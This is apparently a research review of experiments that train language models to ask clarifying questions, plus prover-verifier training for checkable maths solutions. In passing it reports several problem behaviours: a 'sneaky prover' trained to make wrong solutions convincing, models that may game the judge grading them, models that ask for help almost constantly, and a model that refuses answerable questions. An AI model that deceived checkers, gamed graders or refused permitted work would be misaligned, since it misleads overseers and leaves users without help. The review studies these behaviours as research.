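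This is close to the best a hedge could do, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and put the hedges there. People still accepted more than a third of the wrong moves. The model's own reported doubt barely predicted its errors (AUROC about 0.55). When the researchers placed hedges according to that doubt, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, so such hedges could do more harm than good.

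In written answers, wording matched to the model's confidence helped the readers studied by Steyvers and colleagues but hardly helped the models that Zhu and colleagues used as judges. Readers respond to hedges, so a model that hedges in the wrong places will make them doubt good answers without warning them about its confident mistakes.

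## Training experiments on why models answer directly and how to change it

Researchers have several explanations for why chat models answer unclear requests directly. They can test these explanations by changing what a model learns from and seeing whether it then asks better questions.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that models seldom ask such questions because raters in preference training usually compare possible next replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. If a user asks how long a football game lasts, "Ninety minutes" looks more useful than "Do you mean soccer or American football?", because the benefit of the question only appears a turn later. If they are right, raters who saw the rest of the conversation would favour useful questions,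 and a model trained on their ratings would ask more of them. A similar prediction follows from the argument that test scoring rewards guessing.

Another explanation is that models fail to notice when a request is ambiguous. In that case, rewarding them for asking questions would help only if they also learned to recognise unclear requests, and models told to ask would often ask at the wrong time.

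A third explanation is that users dislike being asked clarifying questions. If they do, raters who mark questions down are reporting a real preference, and seeing the whole conversation would not change their minds. Users would also be less satisfied with a model trained to ask.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi's method, double-turn preference labelling, lets the conversation run for one more exchange before judging the reply:

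1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Users who meant different things reply to each question.
3. A model answers each user in the light of that reply.
4. Each question or direct answer is worth the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.
5. In training, the model learns to prefer whichever is worth more. In a tie, the direct answer wins.

The researchers simulated the users. For each question from AmbigQA and the larger collection it was drawn from, they created one simulated user per accepted answer. The table shows the football question with two such users.

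| First reply | User who means soccer | User who means American football | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ninety minutes." | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | Says soccer, gets 90 minutes: right | Says American football, gets 60 minutes: right | 1.0 |
| "Do you mean a professional game?" | Says yes, gets 90 minutes: right | Says yes, gets 90 minutes: wrong | 0.5 |

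The model learns to prefer the question about the sport over the direct answer, and the direct answer over the question about professionals. If it didn't know how long an American football game lasts and told both users 90 minutes, the question about the sport would score only 0.5, the same as the direct answer, and the direct answer would be preferred. The labels therefore discourage questions whose replies the model can't use.

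However, only the tie rule counts against asking. If a request had ten readings, a question that satisfied two users would beat an answer that satisfied one, even though the other eight users would answer the question and still not be satisfied. A rare reading also counts as much as a common one.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to always ask a question, first on example questions and then on preferences between questions. The single-turn preferences came from an existing reward model trained to score replies without the turns that followed. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

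| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models that asked every user a clarifying question scored roughly 4 to 5 points higher when trained on double-turn preferences than on single-turn ones. Models that could choose whether to ask did so about 56 to 61 per cent of the time, and double-turn training raised their scores by 0.9 to 4.3 points.

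The paper also reports a 3-point improvement in deciding when to ask. With Llama 2, the trained model scored 61.9 per cent on whether it answered directly when it had the right answer to a clear question, compared with 60.1 and 57.7 per cent for two earlier methods. But it scored only 53.7 per cent when measured against human labels of which questions were ambiguous, barely better than random choice at 52.1 per cent. A separate classifier scored 59.0 per cent.

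These results support the first explanation less directly than they seem to. The comparison between single-turn and double-turn preferences involved only questions, so it shows how to choose a better question but does not show why a model answers instead of asking. The double-turn labels also used the expected answers, which the single-turn reward model did not have, and this may explain some of the gain.

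The simulated users may also have helped too much. On questions with only one accepted answer, where there was no second reading to rule out, Llama 3 scored 42.9 when it always asked a clarifying question and 31.2 when it answered directly. The simulated users knew the answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright, the remaining replies could still contain hints that a real user could not have given.

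All the answers were a few words long, and no model could cover both readings in its reply, which would have suited the football question. The researchers also used separate models to ask clarifying questions and to answer. A chatbot would need one model to do both, and merging them lowered the scores by 2 to 4 points.

### Looking further ahead

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer conversations. After each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns at most. The reward depends on how well the task turns out, how much text the user has to read and write, and a model judge's rating of how interactive the exchange is.

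They also applied the same measures to the immediate reply alone. On a document-writing task, the version that looked ahead produced better documents and more interaction with less text. This is a cleaner test of the first explanation than Zhang and colleagues' comparison, because both versions used the same measures.

The researchers then had 201 people write documents with an anonymous assistant. People who used the model trained to look ahead were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than those who used conventionally trained models. This is evidence that people don't generally dislike questions. But the model also offered more suggestions, so its questions may not explain the whole difference. Writers can also usually say what tone they want, whereas someone checking the length of a football game might find any question annoying.

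### Missing details and false premises

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, a set of 800 problems adapted from tests of maths, medicine, science and general reasoning. In half of them, a language model removed important details or made them vague. One asks for a diagnosis from a heart tracing but leaves out the patient's age, medical history and what the tracing shows. In the other half, the user confidently states something false. One user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin release, and asks why it seldom causes low blood sugar. The model being tested should correct the claim before answering.

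Each problem has a list of details to obtain or claims to correct. A judge model plays the user, reveals only what the tested model asks for, and grades the final answer, which must come by the third turn.

The researchers used these lists to calculate rewards while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that addressed nothing on the list. It earned 0.8 for a question that covered some of the list and 1 for a question that covered all of it. On the last turn, it earned 1 for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and lost 2 for asking another question. The researchers trained one version on missing details and another on false premises.

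| Model | Missing details: right answers | Missing details: all obtained | False premises: right answers | False premises: all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 84.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 73.0% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 18.8% |
| Prompt to ask first | 49.1% | 50.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
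| Trained on false premises | 61.7% | 80.7% | 54.8% | 89.4% |

Both trained versions beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems with missing details but did much worse on those with false premises. Gemini got 57 per cent of the missing-detail problems right but obtained all the missing details in only 12 per cent, which means many of those details can't have been essential. The version trained on false premises corrected more of them than the other version but gave fewer right answers. In 46 per cent of the false-premise problems, it also asked an unnecessary question after everything on the list had been settled.

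One result is a reason to be cautious about the grading. On complete medical exam questions, the two trained versions scored 93.6 and 99.2 per cent, up from 65.3 per cent before training. Learning to ask questions doesn't explain the rise, because there was nothing to ask. The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded this test, so the models may have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly, or they may have seen similar questions in training. The main result for missing details is more reliable, because a different judge also ranked the trained model above the original.

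### Using disagreement to decide when to ask

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, tackled the second explanation by looking for a sign of ambiguity that a model could learn from. Five different models answer the same request, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of how divided the answers are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If three models say a football game lasts 90 minutes and two say 60, H is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. If all five agree, it is 0. The program treats a request as uncertain when H is at least 0.45. With natural logarithms, a single dissenter among five gives 0.50, so the threshold amounts to any disagreement at all.

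A language model also judges whether the request lacks information, and another decides when the two signals conflict. When a question is needed, a model writes three candidate questions and simulates the user's reply to each. The five models then answer again, and the program keeps the question that reduces H the most. For example, if the reply is "soccer" and all five models now answer 90 minutes, H falls by 0.67.

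This process produced about 10,000 training examples for an 8-billion-parameter model. The trained model decides whether to ask a clarifying question without using the other five. The table shows how often several models made this decision correctly on three test sets. ClariLM is an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples.

| Model | ClariLM's test set | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
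| Qwen3-8B without this training | 55.7% | 82.9% | 53.1% |
| Trained on disagreement alone | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Trained on all signals, examples only | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| CLAIM, with reinforcement learning | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| ClariLM | 81.3% | 89.7% | 64.2% |

CLAIM matched ClariLM overall with far fewer examples. The IN3 result means little, however, because the published percentages imply that 95 of IN3's 108 requests needed a question. A model that always asked would therefore score 88 per cent, slightly more than CLAIM. Choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement also helped models trained on examples, which asked about the right missing detail 55 per cent of the time on ClariLM's test set, compared with 43 per cent without this step.

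Disagreement alone was a poor way to identify which requests to clarify on CLAMBER, perhaps because models also disagree when they don't know the answer. Asking the user a question can't supply that knowledge, so *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) simulates several users' replies and measures how much the users' intentions differ, rather than how much the answers differ. This method chose which requests to clarify better than the other methods tested in four of six combinations of model and task.

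### When the reward for asking is too high

Rewarding a model for asking can teach it to ask all the time. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on unclear images. In one task, blocks hide an object, and the model can ask the user to move them. The models recognised about 80 per cent of objects in clear images, but only about 18 per cent when they had to request a better view first.

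The researchers then trained two small models, giving 1 point for a correct answer, *r* points for a valid request for help and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being correct, it earns *p* points on average by answering and *r* by asking, so it should ask whenever *p* is below *r*. When *r* is 0.5, it should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong, but when *r* is 1, it should ask even if it is 99 per cent sure.

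The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-VL-3B on video clips, where it could ask to see earlier or later frames.

| Reward for asking | Accuracy | Requests per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 5.4% | 18.6 |

When asking earned the same reward as a correct answer, the model asked almost constantly and its accuracy fell below where it had started. The 5.4 per cent applies to this one task, but the model averaged 15.1 requests per problem across all seven tasks. Under the same equal reward, the other model, LLaVA-NeXT, averaged 3.7 requests and its accuracy rose from 4.5 to 40.7 per cent. Equal rewards thus removed the incentive to stop asking, but how much a model asked also depended on the model.

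AskBench's training had a related weakness because it included no clear problems, only ones with something missing or false. On a separate set of tasks, the original Qwen model answered all the clear requests directly, while the trained versions did so for 62.5 and 50 per cent. Those percentages are probably based on only eight clear tasks. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes the same problem with abstention. The model refused far more answerable questions when there was no penalty for doing so.

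### Prompts, examples and rewards

A developer who wants a model to ask more clarifying questions can request them in the prompt, which is much cheaper than training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compared both approaches on Qwen2.5-7B. Many of its tests used questions about financial tables, such as one where it is unclear whether the user wants the amount for 2018 or 2019.

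Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards the timing and the content of questions separately. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns only the reward for a right answer. Each question also earns a reward based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. For example, if the reply "2018" raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the question earns 0.3 × ln(0.8 / 0.4), or about 0.21.

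| Method | F1 score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on examples | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask a clarifying question, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk asked more often about ambiguous requests, but only about 16 per cent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of its questions would still go to users who had been clear. CIGAsk also learned from human labels of which requests were ambiguous, and most real conversations lack such labels.

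Other experiments found limited gains from prompts. In CollabLLM's maths task, a prompt to be more proactive raised accuracy from 11.0 to 12.5 per cent, while the best training method raised it to 16.5. Hints in ProactiveBench increased accuracy by about 8 points, but in 16 per cent of cases the models kept requesting help until they reached the limit. *One More Turn, Less Regret* reports that prompts made some models more efficient and others better at working out what the user meant.

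Training on examples of good conversations was not reliable either. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), this training lowered a Qwen model's score on writing tasks from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.65. The AskBench model trained on examples answered more of the problems with missing details, but its score on health conversations fell from 0.526 to 0.247. An example shows the model one good question but not what would have happened if it had answered instead, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model try both asking and answering.

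Most of these comparisons used small models. Larger models may benefit more from prompting, as GPT-4.1 did when ClarifyMT-Bench explicitly gave it the choice to ask.

### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewards can also change how models justify their answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model to solve school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

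Their remedy, prover-verifier training, repeats two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In its helpful role it tries to be right and convincing, and in its sneaky role it tries to be wrong and convincing.

Each new verifier also trains on solutions from earlier provers, so it learns to catch the tricks that worked before. The prover's reward depends on how each solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. If a solution scores 0.8 above average, the prover gains 0.8 when the answer suits its role and loses 0.8 when it doesn't, so a helpful prover loses points for a convincing wrong solution. If the solution scores no better than average, the prover loses 1 point.

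By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the share of problems solved at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

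Training worked well with a verifier built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, people found the solutions hard to follow. The method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes, the sneaky prover. People found its errors harder to spot in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

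Kirchner and colleagues mainly compared their method with the original model and the one trained for correctness, so it is unclear how much they could have achieved by prompting the model to show its working briefly and plainly. Zhu and colleagues' rewriting experiments suggest that changing the style alone would do little.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for their version of ordinary prover-verifier training. That baseline may have scored low partly because its model could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Even if they are easier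 to check, they need not describe how the solver reached its answer.

Two approaches from 2025 build more directly on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting its claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how Self-Proving Models learn to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that checks each answer when the model gives it. Research on neural interactive proofs examines when such training leads to a valid proof system. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses existing models without further training and relies on the verifier's verdict to help decide whether to report or withhold an answer.

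*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found that training only for correctness made reasoning harder to follow, while training for faithfulness made it easier. But a model judged the reasoning, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can read smoothly but skip steps that only a strong model can fill in.

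### Which explanation fits best

The evidence best supports a broad version of the first explanation, that models seldom ask questions because training seldom rewards them for what a question achieves later. When researchers rewarded later results, small models asked more useful questions, and CollabLLM's comparison suggests that looking ahead itself contributed to this. The role of human raters is less certain. None of these experiments compared matching models trained on ratings from people who saw one turn and from people who saw the whole conversation, and *Grounding Gaps* found no clear fall in clarifying questions after preference training.

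Failure to notice ambiguity is a weaker explanation for why models seldom ask. The models Su and Cardie tested often recognised ambiguity when told to judge it, but almost always answered anyway. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, and even CIGAsk questioned a quarter of the users who had been clear. Poor judgement of ambiguity therefore explains why models ask at the wrong times better than it explains why they seldom ask. Models do have some information that could help them decide when to ask. *FinInteract* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify the type of ambiguity from the internal activity of open models. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models tended to ask about items they would otherwise have got wrong, but only 42 per cent of one model's questions were relevant to the task.

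There is little evidence that users dislike questions in general. Participants in the CollabLLM study were happier with the assistant that asked more questions, but nobody has run the same test on quick factual requests, where people have the most reason to be impatient.

Nearly all the models trained to ask clarifying questions had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on the largest models. Size seems to help. The 3-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk asked a question in response to 54 per cent of ambiguous requests and 18 per cent of clear ones, while the 7-billion version did so for 87 and 26 per cent. A much larger model might learn to ask more selectively, or a prompt alone might make it selective enough that training would add little. To test the raters' role, a developer could have one group rate single replies and another rate the same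 replies after finishing the conversation, then train one copy of a large model on each set of ratings.
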